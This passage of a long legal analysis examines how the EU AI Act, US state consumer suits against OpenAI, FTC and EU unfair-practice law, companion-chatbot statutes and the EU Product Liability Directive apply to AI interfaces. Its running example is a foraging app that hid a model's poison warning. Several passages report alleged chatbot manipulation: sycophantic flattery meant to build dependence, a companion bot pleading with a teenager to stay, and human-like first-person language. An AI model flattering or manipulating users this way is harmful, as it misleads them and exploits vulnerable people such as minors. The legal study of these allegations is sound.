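A related duty in Article 4 already applies to systems that are not high-risk: providers and deployers must take measures to support AI literacy among their staff. The Omnibus weakened this duty, which now expressly does not require companies to guarantee any particular level of knowledge. The duty does not cover customers. The shop chain would have to help the adviser who approves plants understand the app. A short briefing on how often the ticks are wrong would be a good start, but the chain can't write one unless Company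 A supplies the figures.

### The bans on manipulation and exploitation

Article 5 contains the Act's strictest rules, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. Article 5(1)(a) bans AI systems that manipulate people, but only if they meet all of these conditions. The system must use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" techniques. The techniques must aim to materially distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. They must also cause people to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

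The green tick meets several of these conditions. It hid information that the customer needed, the customer might well have left the plant alone after seeing the warning, and a stay in hospital is surely significant harm. The word "purposefully" is harder to satisfy, because Company A wanted a clean screen and a careless design is not obviously a manipulative technique. The case against Company A would be stronger if internal messages showed that it removed the percentage because users who saw it stopped using the app. Under Recital 29 of the Act, the company need not have intended the harm.

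Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, even if they use no deceptive technique. The ban again applies only where this materially distorts behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Suppose a companion chatbot begs a 13-year-old not to log off. Ten extra minutes on one evening would not be significant harm, but months of lost sleep and missed school might be, since Recital 29 includes harm that accumulates over time. A regulator would still have to show that the chatbot exploited the child's age, and the company might reply that the chatbot begs users of every age to stay.

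The list of vulnerabilities also omits loneliness by itself, although a 30-year-old who is lonely after a divorce is vulnerable in the everyday sense. Ordinary dark patterns will often fall below the harm threshold. If an AI sales assistant tricks someone into an unwanted €10 subscription, the loss is probably too small. However, Article 5(1)(a) also covers significant harm to a group, and a company that did this to a million people would have taken €10 million.

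The bans that took effect on 2 December 2026 are more specific about design. They cover AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. Under the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a provider breaks the law if the system is intended to produce such material, or if the system's "design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functionalities" make such material a foreseeable and reproducible outcome and the system lacks adequate safeguards.

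An app builder could therefore violate the ban because of its interface, even if another company trained the model. For example, it might license a general image model and add a "change outfit" slider that reliably produces nude pictures of real people when a user drags it to one end. A deployer, by contrast, breaks the ban only if it uses the system for the purpose of producing the forbidden material. The European Parliament and the Council of the European Union list possible safeguards in the model, such as training it to refuse, and in the product around it, such as filters and ways to report abuse.

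This wording covers harm caused by the interface as well as by the model, whatever the provider's purpose. If the ban on manipulation were worded the same way, Company A's wish for a clean screen would matter much less.

### When a product changes hands

Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, the company that designed a high-risk system loses its role as provider to another company in three situations.

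| What the new company does | Example |
|---|---|
| Puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system | A clinic chain rebrands the triage app |
| Substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk | A reseller replaces the model inside the triage app |
| Changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk | A hospital uses the consumer foraging app for triage |

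The new company takes on the provider's duties, including those for the instructions and the screen. After a rebranding, the companies can divide the duties differently by contract. Transferring the duties to a clinic chain that rebrands a system is sensible, because patients and staff will see the chain's name. But the chain may know little about how the screen works, and the company that designed it will no longer count as the system's provider.

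The Omnibus therefore specified that the original provider must help by supplying technical documentation, giving reasonable technical access and disclosing "known limitations and failure modes". If Company A's logs showed that the app discarded warnings, that would be a failure mode worth disclosing.

The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. That is fair to a small company whose hiking app ends up in a hospital without its knowledge. But a large developer could put the same ban in its standard terms and then owe no help under this rule to any customer that ignored it. The customer would still become a provider, with all of a provider's duties but less information.

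Under Article 25, the provider of a high-risk system must also have a written agreement with the companies that supply its components, setting out the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The Omnibus added AI models to the list of components. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt unless the tool is a general-purpose model. If Company M's model were part of the triage app, the agreement could require M to explain what the model's percentages mean. Company A could not then easily claim that it had thought 72% was a safe figure.

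### What general-purpose model developers owe builders

Article 53 sets the main supply-chain duty for systems that are not high-risk. Developers of general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, must give documentation to companies that intend to build on those models. The documentation must enable the companies to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to meet their own duties under the Act. Annex XII lists the minimum contents, including the tasks the model is meant for, the developer's acceptable use policies, the format of inputs and outputs, and the technical means of integrating the model. Open-source models are exempt unless they pose systemic risks. Developers can use a separate EU code of practice for general-purpose models to show that they comply.

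This documentation can prevent some interface mistakes. If the developer of a general-purpose model explains that its confidence scores are unreliable for images, a builder has less excuse for displaying those scores as green ticks. But the documentation covers the model in general, and the developer is unlikely to have measured its error rate on wild mushrooms in Poland, so the builder still needs to test its own product.

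Article 53 would probably not apply to Company M, because a model that only recognises plants is not general-purpose. The duty to make a written agreement would not apply either, because the foraging app is not high-risk. Company M would therefore owe Company A no information under these rules, although it could describe the dangers quite precisely because the model has the narrow purpose of identifying edible plants.

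More information would not have prevented the poisoning, because Company A deleted the warning it already had. Article 53 requires a model developer to inform the builder, but it does not require the builder to pass that information on to the user.

### The foraging app and the case for risk tiers

The foraging app is probably not high-risk. Identifying plants for consumers is not among the uses in Annex III. The app also falls outside the rule for safety components, which applies only if it belongs to a product that is covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I and needs an outside assessment. A phone app for foragers fits neither condition, so it doesn't matter that the Omnibus counts an AI system as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety.

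The app may not even need an AI notice. A customer sends one photograph and gets one result. This resembles a single question and answer, which the Commission includes in the notice requirement, but it also resembles a route planner, which the Commission excludes. If the app had a chat box for follow-up questions, it would clearly need a notice. Company A could then comply by displaying "You are interacting with an AI system" above the green tick.

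There are good reasons not to regulate every app as strictly as a medical triage system. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks throughout the product's life, keep detailed technical documentation, run a quality management system and have the product assessed before launch. A three-person company with an app that identifies garden birds might give up if it had to do all this, and users would gain little, because misidentifying a bird harms nobody. Regulators would also have less time for systems that affect people's jobs, benefits or liberty. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union had a similar concern when they narrowed the definition of a safety component, fearing that the old one would extend high-risk status further than the risks justified.

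The tiers also make the law more predictable. A company can check its product against a list before starting work. If the law instead covered any interface that might cause overreliance, the company would not know in advance whether its product was included. The AI Act also need not address every danger, because consumer protection and product liability law still apply to systems outside the high-risk tier.

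But Annex III sorts systems by field of use, and the danger of an interface also depends on how much the screen conceals, how likely people are to act on what it shows and what happens when they do. A companion chatbot for lonely adults can do serious harm without being on the list. The Commission can add new uses to Annex III on its own only within the areas already listed, such as education and employment, so covering foraging apps would probably take new legislation.

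The tiers can also give the most protection to the people who need it least. A trained nurse with colleagues nearby would get a screen designed for oversight, and the hospital would get accuracy figures and have to monitor the app. An untrained forager alone in a wood would get at most a notice that the app uses AI.

Lawmakers could correct this without classifying the foraging app as high-risk, because Company A did not need a quality management system or an outside assessment to display the model's warning. Under the Act as it stands, the hospitalized customer can complain to a national authority, but the authority may find that Company A broke none of the Act's rules. The customer would have to seek any compensation under other laws.

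## Consumer protection law and the state suits against OpenAI

Consumer protection law could apply to the green tick even where the AI Act does not. It prohibits businesses from misleading people about their products or treating them unfairly, so it covers a foraging app as well as a medical system, regardless of who trained the model. Government agencies do much of the enforcement, and they can often act before anyone gets hurt.

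At least ten US states sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws in 2026. Florida sued in June. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits on 14 October, and Texas sued on 23 October.

### Florida's complaint

Florida is suing five OpenAI entities and Sam Altman. Its *Complaint* (2026) has ten counts, four of them under the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act. The others include negligence, design defect, failure to warn and public nuisance. According to News From The States, the complaint opens with a screenshot in which OpenAI describes ChatGPT's parental controls as "Built with safety in mind", to which Florida responds "Not so."

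| What OpenAI told or showed the public | Florida's objection |
|---|---|
| "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default" | Teenagers who use it risk self-harm, addiction and cognitive decline |
| Safety is "core to our mission" | OpenAI knew that ChatGPT often gave false or dangerous information |
| GPT-5 is a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket" | ChatGPT makes basic errors in law, tax and medicine |
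| Adverts in which ChatGPT helps to run a 2,000-acre farm or manage someone's health | The adverts don't mention that it can be wrong |
| ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing | OpenAI undermined safety in pursuit of profit |
| ChatGPT uses "I" and emotional language | This falsely suggests that it has human characteristics |

The promise about teenagers is probably the easiest to test, because a court can compare it with what ChatGPT did when teenagers used it. A company's description of its mission is much harder to disprove. US courts generally treat vague boasts as "puffery", which reasonable people don't take literally, and OpenAI could argue that the line about experts is puffery too.

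Some of Florida's evidence is weaker than it appears. The complaint cites a study in which about 45% of AI answers about the news contained errors, but the study covered several chatbots, so the figure is not ChatGPT's error rate. It also cites an analysis of 47,000 conversations in which ChatGPT told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no". This ratio is consistent with flattery, but it doesn't show how often "no" would have been the right answer.

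In its complaint, Florida also objects to features of the product. ChatGPT's memory was on by default, its replies suggested more topics to discuss, and the free version did not verify users' ages. Parental controls work only if a family links the teenager's account to a parent's, and even then parents receive alerts only in "limited situations". For its consumer law claims, Florida doesn't have to separate the model from the app, because it accuses OpenAI of misleading or unfair conduct in selling the whole product.

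The claim about "I" is harder to prove. Florida relies on an experiment in which people had to guess which of two partners was human, and chose an OpenAI model more often than the real person. But people who open ChatGPT already know it is software. Florida's argument is stronger for children, who may not fully understand the difference between software and a person, and for adults who know that ChatGPT is software but come to believe it is conscious.

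Florida can seek up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and a violation counts as wilful if the company should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. The total depends on how the court counts violations. If OpenAI showed one misleading advert to 50,000 Floridians, the maximum penalty would be $10,000 if the court counted one violation, or $500 million if it counted one per viewer.

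Altman could also have to pay personally. Florida alleges that he directed the unlawful conduct himself and chose which ChatGPT features went into production. In *Garcia*, by contrast, the attempt to sue Character.AI's founders in Florida depended on showing that their company was a sham. Texas also wants to hold Altman personally liable, which Smalley (2026) calls unusual in *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety*.

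In September Florida asked for a temporary injunction, which would apply while the case continues. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that the state wants the court to keep minors off ChatGPT and to stop OpenAI from misrepresenting its safety and accuracy. The state also wants ChatGPT to stop using first-person language and prolonging conversations, and OpenAI to stop developing new models without independent safeguards. Courts often order companies to stop making false claims. An order banning first-person language would go much further, because it would also apply to conversations with adults whom nobody has misled.

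### The October suits and OpenAI's response

The eight states that sued on 14 October share lawyers, and their complaints contain long identical passages, according to Bernard and Hendrix. The statements the states challenge include the age ratings of 12+ and 13+ that OpenAI claimed for its app. A parent might well rely more on an age rating than on a company's mission statement.

Arizona makes a more inventive claim about dark patterns. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*, the state accuses OpenAI of hiding its use of human-like behaviour and sycophancy to make users dependent. Flattery such as "what a thoughtful question" is hard to call a false statement because it barely states a fact. Arizona avoids that problem by arguing that OpenAI deceived users by not telling them what the flattery was for. The state would then have to show that OpenAI used flattery to make users dependent.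 OpenAI blames the problems with its April 2025 update on training signals that gave too much weight to short-term approval, which suggests poor judgement more than an intent to make users dependent.

Montana can rely on a privacy law that doesn't require a misleading statement. The law prohibits companies from using a "system design feature to significantly increase, sustain, or extend a minor's use" without consent, which must come from a parent if the user is a child. A court could apply that rule to a reply that ends by inviting the user to keep talking, whether the invitation came from the system prompt or the weights.

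Arkansas also alleges negligence, defective design and breaches of its privacy law for children and teenagers. Iowa seeks higher penalties for harm to older people, pointing out that OpenAI runs events to teach them to use AI.

OpenAI responded that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). It also said it wanted policies that apply to the whole industry rather than one company. In August it had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, which has stronger safeguards for subjects such as suicide and sex. According to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), the incidents in the states' complaints may all date from before that launch.

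A safer product doesn't excuse earlier violations, but it could persuade a court that an injunction is unnecessary. The states doubt that the new version is less dangerous, and the advocacy group Common Sense Media reported in October that some of the new version's protections did not work as intended. OpenAI has fought to keep Florida's case away from a state jury, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*.

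### Deception and unfairness under the FTC Act

Many state consumer laws resemble Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" across most of the US economy. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces Section 5, and individuals can't sue under it.

The FTC set out its test for deception in a 1983 policy statement. A statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what they choose or do. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company intended to mislead anyone or that anyone was actually misled. It considers the overall impression, so an accurate sentence in small print may not correct a misleading headline. If a company aims a product at children, the FTC considers how an ordinary child would understand the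 message.

A practice can be unfair without misleading anyone. Under the FTC Act, an unfair practice must cause or be likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that outweighs any benefits to consumers or competition. Florida's complaint cites that test and an older, looser one, under which a practice is unfair if it offends public policy and is "immoral, unethical, oppressive, unscrupulous or substantially injurious to consumers". Florida might therefore win under its own law on facts that would not satisfy the FTC's test.

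The FTC has applied these rules to interfaces before. In 2022 it accused Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, of arranging buttons so confusingly that players bought items by accident, and Epic agreed to pay $245 million for refunds. The FTC would find it harder to prove substantial injury from months of growing attachment to a chatbot because, unlike accidental purchases, attachment leaves no record of who lost money and how much.

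In January 2025 the FTC referred a complaint about Snap's My AI chatbot to the Justice Department, citing alleged risks to young users. Snap had built My AI on other companies' models, including OpenAI's, but the referral concerned Snap, which had offered the chatbot to teenagers.

That September the FTC opened an inquiry into companion chatbots, which are designed to sustain a social or emotional relationship with their users. It ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test for harm to children, make money from engagement and inform users of risks. The FTC can issue such orders to study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law.

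On 14 October 2026, the day the eight states sued, the FTC reportedly sent formal investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic. Each was more than 50 pages long and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, according to an Axios report that Zweifel-Keegan quotes. Such demands can lead to a lawsuit but are not findings of wrongdoing, and these seem to concern the companies' general safety practices more than companionship.

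### Misleading design in EU law

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 prohibits misleading actions, misleading omissions and aggressive practices such as undue influence. As under the FTC's approach, a business can mislead people with accurate information if the overall presentation is deceptive. Hiding important information or displaying it unclearly can also break the rules.

The practice must be likely to cause the average consumer to make a "transactional decision" they would not otherwise have made, such as buying a product, paying for it or keeping it. The European Commission interprets this to include continuing to use a free service. If a practice foreseeably affects people who are especially vulnerable because of age, infirmity or credulity, the test is how an average member of that group would respond.

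The Directive can therefore apply to tricks that fall below the AI Act's threshold of significant harm. It would ordinarily cover an AI sales assistant that manipulates someone into an unwanted €10 subscription. A companion chatbot that pleads with a lonely subscriber not to cancel might also be exerting undue influence, although a regulator would have to show more than that the chatbot's goodbye was emotional.

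Article 25 of the Digital Services Act prohibits online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. An online platform is a service that stores information from its users and spreads it to the public, such as a social network or marketplace, so a private conversation with a chatbot doesn't fit the definition. But a companion app might be a platform to the extent that users publish characters for others to find.

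Article 25 also exempts most small companies and leaves out practices that the 2005 Directive or EU data protection law already covers. Designating a chatbot as a very large search engine would bring other duties but would not by itself make Article 25 apply.

In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, partly because anyone could pay for the blue tick that marked an account as "verified". The Commission found that this deceived users because X did not meaningfully check who was behind the account. Company A's green tick is at least as misleading and far more dangerous, but Article 25 of the Act doesn't cover it, because the foraging app gives each customer a private answer.

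The planned Digital Fairness Act could fill some of these gaps. The Commission consulted the public in 2025 on dark patterns, addictive design and unfair personalisation, and scheduled a proposal in its work programme for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and the member states must agree on any proposal before it becomes law, so new duties are probably years away.

### Laws that prescribe the interface

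Some US states now specify what a companion chatbot must show its users. New York's law took effect in November 2025 and California's SB 243 in January 2026. The law firm Baker McKenzie describes New York's definition of a companion chatbot as narrower because it depends on specific design features.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots covered | Human-like systems that can meet a user's social needs | Systems that remember past conversations, ask unprompted emotional questions and sustain a personal dialogue |
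| Operator | Whoever makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in the state | Whoever operates or provides an AI companion for a user |
| AI notice | When a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, and always for known minors | At the start, though no more than once a day, and every three hours of continued use |
| Break reminder | Every three hours for known minors | None |
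| Crisis protocol | Prevent suicide and self-harm content, refer users at risk to crisis services and publish the details | Detect signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer users to crisis services |
| Who can sue | Anyone injured by a violation | The attorney general |
| Money at stake | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Up to $15,000 a day |

Three hours is a long time to wait for a reminder. Meta's settlement with the states requires the first prompt after 15 minutes. Under a three-hour rule, a teenager who chats for four hours would see one reminder if they didn't stop, but might see none if they split the time into two sessions.

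New York's reminder also repeats what most users already know, as did the AI banner that had no detectable effect in the experiment by Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues. California's reminder to take a break at least suggests something the user can do.

New York's definition is easier to apply because a regulator can check each feature, but it is also easier to avoid. A company could stop its chatbot from asking unprompted questions about feelings and change nothing else, and users could remain just as attached to it. California's broader definition might cover a general assistant such as ChatGPT, but a company will find it harder to know in advance whether its product can meet someone's "social needs". California exempts some customer service bots, work tools and video game characters, but a game character can lose the exemption if it discusses subjects unrelated to the game.

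Both states place the duties on the company that provides the chatbot to users. If a start-up licenses a model and builds a companion app, the start-up is the operator, and the model developer doesn't become one merely by granting the licence. That makes sense for reminders, which the start-up can add quickly. Dangerous replies are harder for it to prevent because they depend partly on weights it can't change. The start-up can filter replies or switch models, but it may have little power to make a large developer retrain its model.

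California's private right to sue matters most when the attorney general is busy with other cases. From July 2027, operators in California must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. These reports will be hard to interpret without knowing how many people use each product, because a high number could mean that the protocol works well or that many users are in distress.

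Utah requires mental health chatbots to disclose clearly that they are AI. Washington's companion chatbot law, due to take effect in January 2027, restricts manipulative techniques that keep minors engaged. That restriction addresses the conduct at issue in the OpenAI suits more directly than a requirement for periodic reminders does.

Federal law could override some of these rules. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also called for a federal law that would displace many state AI laws but leave child safety laws in place. An executive order can't repeal a state statute. The suits against OpenAI may also be less vulnerable to federal override than suits brought under AI-specific laws, because they rest mostly on general consumer protection laws, which also cover products such as used cars and diet pills.

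### Applying the rules to the green tick

Company A would face a strong case under the FTC Act. Most people would take a green tick beside a plant's name to mean that the plant is safe to eat. Company A had received a 72% estimate and a warning and hid both. The hidden information is clearly material to someone deciding whether to eat the plant. The line about expert advice in Company A's terms of use would probably not correct the impression the tick created.

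The tick would probably count as unfair too. Company A could argue that customers can avoid injury by checking a field guide, but an unqualified tick gives them little reason to check. A simpler screen has some value to users, but not enough to justify removing a warning about poison.

The FTC could act as soon as it learned how the app worked, even if nobody had yet eaten a misidentified plant. In the EU, a regulator could call the missing warning a misleading omission. Eating a plant is not a transaction with Company A, so the regulator would focus on the customer's decision to download the app, pay for it or keep using it. The companion chatbot laws would not apply, because people don't use plant identifiers for companionship.

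The shop chain might be liable for its own marketing. If its posters promised "safe foraging", the FTC could treat that as a deceptive claim even if the chain didn't know about the missing warning.

Company M is much harder to hold liable. It never addressed the customer, and what it told Company A was accurate. The FTC can pursue a company that gives others the means to deceive, and in 2024 it used that theory against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could generate fake product reviews. But the FTC set aside the resulting order in December 2025. The case against Company M is even weaker if its model returned a warning, because Company A had to remove the warning to mislead anyone. Company M would be more exposed to liability if it had advertised its model to app builders as reliable enough to use without caveats.

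The same gap would appear if a start-up built a companion app on an OpenAI model. The states' strongest claims against OpenAI depend on what it told ChatGPT's users and their parents. A user of the start-up's app may never have seen those statements or known that an OpenAI model generated the replies.

It would be easier to prove that the tick was misleading than to prove the same of most of the statements in the OpenAI suits. The tick was a specific claim, and Company A's logs would show what it left out. "Safe" is much vaguer when it describes a product that answers questions on almost any subject. A court would have to decide how safe a reasonable parent expected ChatGPT to be. OpenAI would point to its notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes, and the court could consider that notice when judging the overall impression.

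Enforcement also depends on who holds office and what they choose to pursue. Nine of the ten attorneys general suing OpenAI are Republicans, and Ken Paxton of Texas was running for the US Senate when he filed his state's suit. By comparison, 42 attorneys general joined the 2023 litigation against Meta. The politics don't make the allegations false. Still, a family in a state that hasn't sued won't benefit from penalties paid to one that has, and a foraging app with a few thousand users might never attract a regulator's attention.

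Even a successful case might not pay the customer's hospital bill, because civil penalties generally go to the government. Many states let consumers sue under their consumer protection laws, but some limit what consumers can recover, and Florida's act excludes claims for personal injury or death. A customer poisoned in Florida might get back the price of the app under that act, but would have to sue for negligence or product liability to recover the cost of the injury.

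## The EU Product Liability Directive: defects in how a product is presented

A forager poisoned in the EU could claim the cost of the injury under product liability law without proving that anyone was careless. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces rules from 1985, under which lawyers disagreed about whether software was a product. It covers products that first reach the EU market, or first come into use there, after 8 December 2026. The original text said 9 December, but the EU corrected it in May 2026.

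If Company A launched the foraging app before the cut-off, the old rules would still apply unless a later update substantially modified it. Suppose an update made the app more dangerous by replacing the percentage with the green tick. Unless product safety law sets its own test, the update would count as a substantial modification only if it also changed the app's original performance, purpose or type in a way that A's first risk assessment did not foresee. A could argue that only the display had changed and the app still did the same job.

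A directive takes effect through national laws, and many countries were slow to pass them. *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey by the law firm Reed Smith from about August, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. According to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026), Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October and the government published it on 27 October. Austria still had only a ministry draft on 4 December. Other countries may have finished since the survey.

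An injured person generally can't sue a company directly under a directive. In a country that misses the deadline, they would depend mainly on the old national law, although judges would have to interpret it in line with the new Directive as far as possible.

### Software is a product, but information is not

Under the new rules, software is a product whether it runs on a phone or in the cloud, and whether or not the customer pays for it. The main exception is free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity. If Company A had built its app on a volunteer project's model, A, not the volunteers, would be liable for the model's defects.

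The directive does not treat information as a product. Its recitals, which explain the binding articles, give e-books and media files as examples of content that product liability should not cover. The rules would therefore not apply to an e-book that listed a poisonous plant as edible, but they probably would apply to the foraging app, because it is software that analyses the customer's photograph and produces a verdict.

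A chatbot that writes three paragraphs about the same plant is a harder case, because the customer relies on its words much as they would on the e-book's, but the words come from running software. Judge Conway faced a similar problem in *Garcia* when she separated the app from the ideas expressed in it, and European courts will have to decide for themselves how to separate the two.

### When a misleading screen is a defect

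Under Article 7 of the Directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the product's presentation, labelling, design and instructions, its reasonably foreseeable use and the needs of the people it is meant for. The 1985 directive already mentioned presentation, but the test now clearly applies to software, and therefore to what an app shows on its screen.

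The product here is the whole app, so it can be defective even if Company M's model works as specified. A court would ask what the public at large is entitled to expect from a green tick beside a plant's name. At the least, people could expect the app not to show the tick after receiving and discarding advice against eating the plant. The test is objective, so it doesn't matter whether this customer was unusually trusting.

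Under the directive's recitals, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. If the app is defective, Company A could not make it safe by pointing to the line about expert advice in its terms of use. Foreseeable use also includes some misuse, such as mistakes by children or by people who aren't concentrating. Company A should have expected that a forager might glance at the tick in the rain and read nothing else.

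A warning on the screen itself could still help A. Displaying the model's full answer would present the app as a rough guide, so the public would expect less of it. The warning would then help make the product acceptably safe, though a court might struggle to distinguish this from using a warning to excuse a defect.

The customer could also argue that the app failed to protect them. Courts must consider whether a product meant to prevent damage, such as a smoke alarm, failed to do so, and people use a foraging app partly to avoid poisoning themselves. A could reply that the app only identifies plants, but that is hard to defend when the app shows a tick meaning "edible".

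Neither a rival app with a better screen nor a later update that restored the warning would by itself prove that A's app was defective. A can't escape liability by showing that the tick first appeared in an update after launch, because A controlled the updates.

### Who is liable

The Directive makes several companies potentially liable for the same defect.

| Role | In the foraging case | Main way to avoid liability |
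|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Company A, which developed the app | Show that the app was not defective or did not cause the injury |
| Own-brand seller | The shop chain, which put its name on the app | The same as for the manufacturer |
| Maker of a defective component | Company M, if its model was defective | Prove that the defect came from the app's design or from A's instructions |
| Importer | Whoever brings a non-EU company's app or model to the EU market | Prove that it did not place the product on the market |
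| Substantial modifier | A reseller that substantially changes the app outside A's control and then supplies it | Prove that the defect was in a part it did not change |
| Distributor | A shop that offers the app under A's name, if the customer can't identify a liable company in the EU | Name such a company, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked |

The shop chain counts as a manufacturer because its branding suggests that it made the app or accepts responsibility for it. It can't avoid liability by proving that A designed the screen. Rebranding under the Directive gives the customer another company to sue, whereas under the AI Act's high-risk rules it transfers the provider's duties from one company to another.

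If Company A were in the United States, the customer could also claim against an importer or A's authorised representative in the EU. If neither existed, the customer could claim against a fulfilment company, which handles tasks such as storing and posting goods. A downloaded app may have none of these. An app store would be liable only if it appeared to supply the app itself or to control the supplier, and then failed to identify a liable company in the EU. The customer could still sue A, but might struggle to collect money from a company with no assets in Europe.

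If Company M's model is sound, it is not a defective component, even if the app built on it is dangerous. Unlike the Florida rule in *Garcia*, Article 8 does not separately make a supplier liable for helping to integrate a sound component.

The defence based on A's instructions is harder to make when those instructions are in a system prompt, such as one telling the model to answer in one word, because A gave them to the model and not to Company M. M would do better to argue that the prompt was part of the app's design, which Article 11 also covers.

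Many businesses that use AI are not manufacturers. Januschewsky gives the example of a tax adviser who uses ChatGPT to draft client letters. In Januschewsky's view, the adviser places no product on the market but is still liable under other rules for mistakes in the letters.

### Getting the evidence

The customer must prove the injury, the defect and the causal link between them. The best evidence would be the text that the app deleted, which the customer never saw.

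Under Article 9 of the Directive, a court can order Company A to disclose relevant evidence it holds once the customer has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, such as a screenshot of the tick and the hospital's diagnosis. The customer could ask for the model's original answer and the code that removed the warning. The request must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets, for example by limiting who sees the documents.

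A company may have to compile evidence in a new document that a court can understand. National drafts differed on this point in June 2026, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington. Denmark's draft allowed courts to order new documents, while Finland's limited orders to existing evidence and ruled out fines.

The disclosure rule applies to defendants, so a customer who sues only Company A would need another legal route to Company M's records. This is a good reason to sue both. The rule also covers only evidence the defendant has. If A kept no record of the model's answers, it might do better in court than a more careful company whose logs proved the claim. The recitals address this by presuming a defect when a product lacks logging that the law requires, but the AI Act's logging duties don't cover an ordinary foraging app.

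### When a court presumes a defect or causation

A court must presume that the app was defective if Company A fails to disclose evidence as ordered. It must also presume a defect if the product breached a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of injury that occurred, so a patient harmed by a triage app could rely on a breach of the AI Act's high-risk duties. A third presumption covers obvious malfunctions, such as a bottle that explodes in normal use. This would probably not help the forager, because the app did what A had programmed it to do.

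Courts can also presume a defect, causation or both when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The claimant must still show that the defect or the causal link is likely. Under the recitals, machine learning is a source of complexity, and claimants need not explain how an AI system works to show that proof is excessively difficult. Finland's and Sweden's drafts set a lower threshold for difficulty, according to Reed Smith, and it isn't clear that the Directive allows this.

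The complexity rule helps claimants more when the fault is in the model than when it is in the interface. It may be impossible to explain why the model identified a leaf as the wrong species, but a programmer could find the line of code that deleted the warning.

The presumption about causation is probably the most valuable one for interface claims. Once the customer has established a defect, the court must presume that it caused the injury if injuries of that kind typically result from such a defect. For example, if the defect is a green tick on a poisonous plant, poisoning is a typical result, so the court must presume that the tick caused it.

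Company A could rebut any of these presumptions, for example with evidence that this customer had ignored the same warning in an earlier version of the app.

The customer has three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the injury, the defect and who could be liable. Because the app hid the warning, the customer might not discover the defect until long after leaving hospital. The right to compensation normally ends ten years after the app reached the market, or 25 years if an injury is slow to appear.

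### The foraging case with €60,000 in losses

Article 13 allows a court to reduce compensation, or refuse it altogether, when the injured person was at fault. Suppose the customer has €15,000 in medical costs, €20,000 in lost earnings and €25,000 for pain and suffering, which national law allows them to recover. If the court reduces the €60,000 total by 10% for the customer's share of the fault, the customer receives €54,000. A third party's contribution to the harm does not reduce what a liable company owes the customer.

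In the first version of the case, the model returned its warning and Company A's app hid it. A and the shop chain are jointly and severally liable, so the customer can collect the full €54,000 from either. Company M owes nothing, assuming the court finds its model sound. If the shop pays, it can try to recover the money, probably all of it, from A, because A designed the screen. If A is bankrupt, the shop bears the loss.

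In the second version, the model returned the plant's name and the word "edible", with no caveat. One mistake would not prove the model defective, since the public can't expect it to be right every time. But Company M sold it for identifying plants people might eat, so a court could well find it defective if it often got photographs like this one wrong and gave no sign of doubt.

The customer could then collect the €54,000 from any of the three companies. A is liable even though M's model caused the problem, because a manufacturer is responsible for defective components it builds into its product. The companies would divide the cost among themselves under national law. The last row of the table shows the result if a court allocates 70% to M, 20% to A and 10% to the shop, and all three companies can pay.

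| | App hid the caveat | Defective model gave no caveat |
|---|---|---|
| What the customer can claim from A | €54,000 | €54,000 |
| What the customer can claim from the shop | €54,000 | €54,000 |
| What the customer can claim from M | Nothing | €54,000 |
| Who finally pays | Probably A alone | M €37,800, A €10,800, shop €5,400 |

These are alternative routes to one payment of €54,000, so the customer can't collect it twice.

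If the court found the model sound in the second version, A and the shop might still be liable. A had turned a fallible answer into an unqualified tick, and the public might reasonably expect a tick to be more reliable than the model was.

Companies can agree by contract which of them finally pays, but the Directive doesn't let them use contracts to limit what they owe the customer. National law can't cap that amount either. If M was a small company when it supplied the model, A could have agreed not to seek repayment from it, and would then be unable to recover M's €37,800 share. The German and Slovak drafts left out the provision allowing such agreements, according to Inside Privacy, and the German government considered it unnecessary because contract law already offered ways to achieve the same result.

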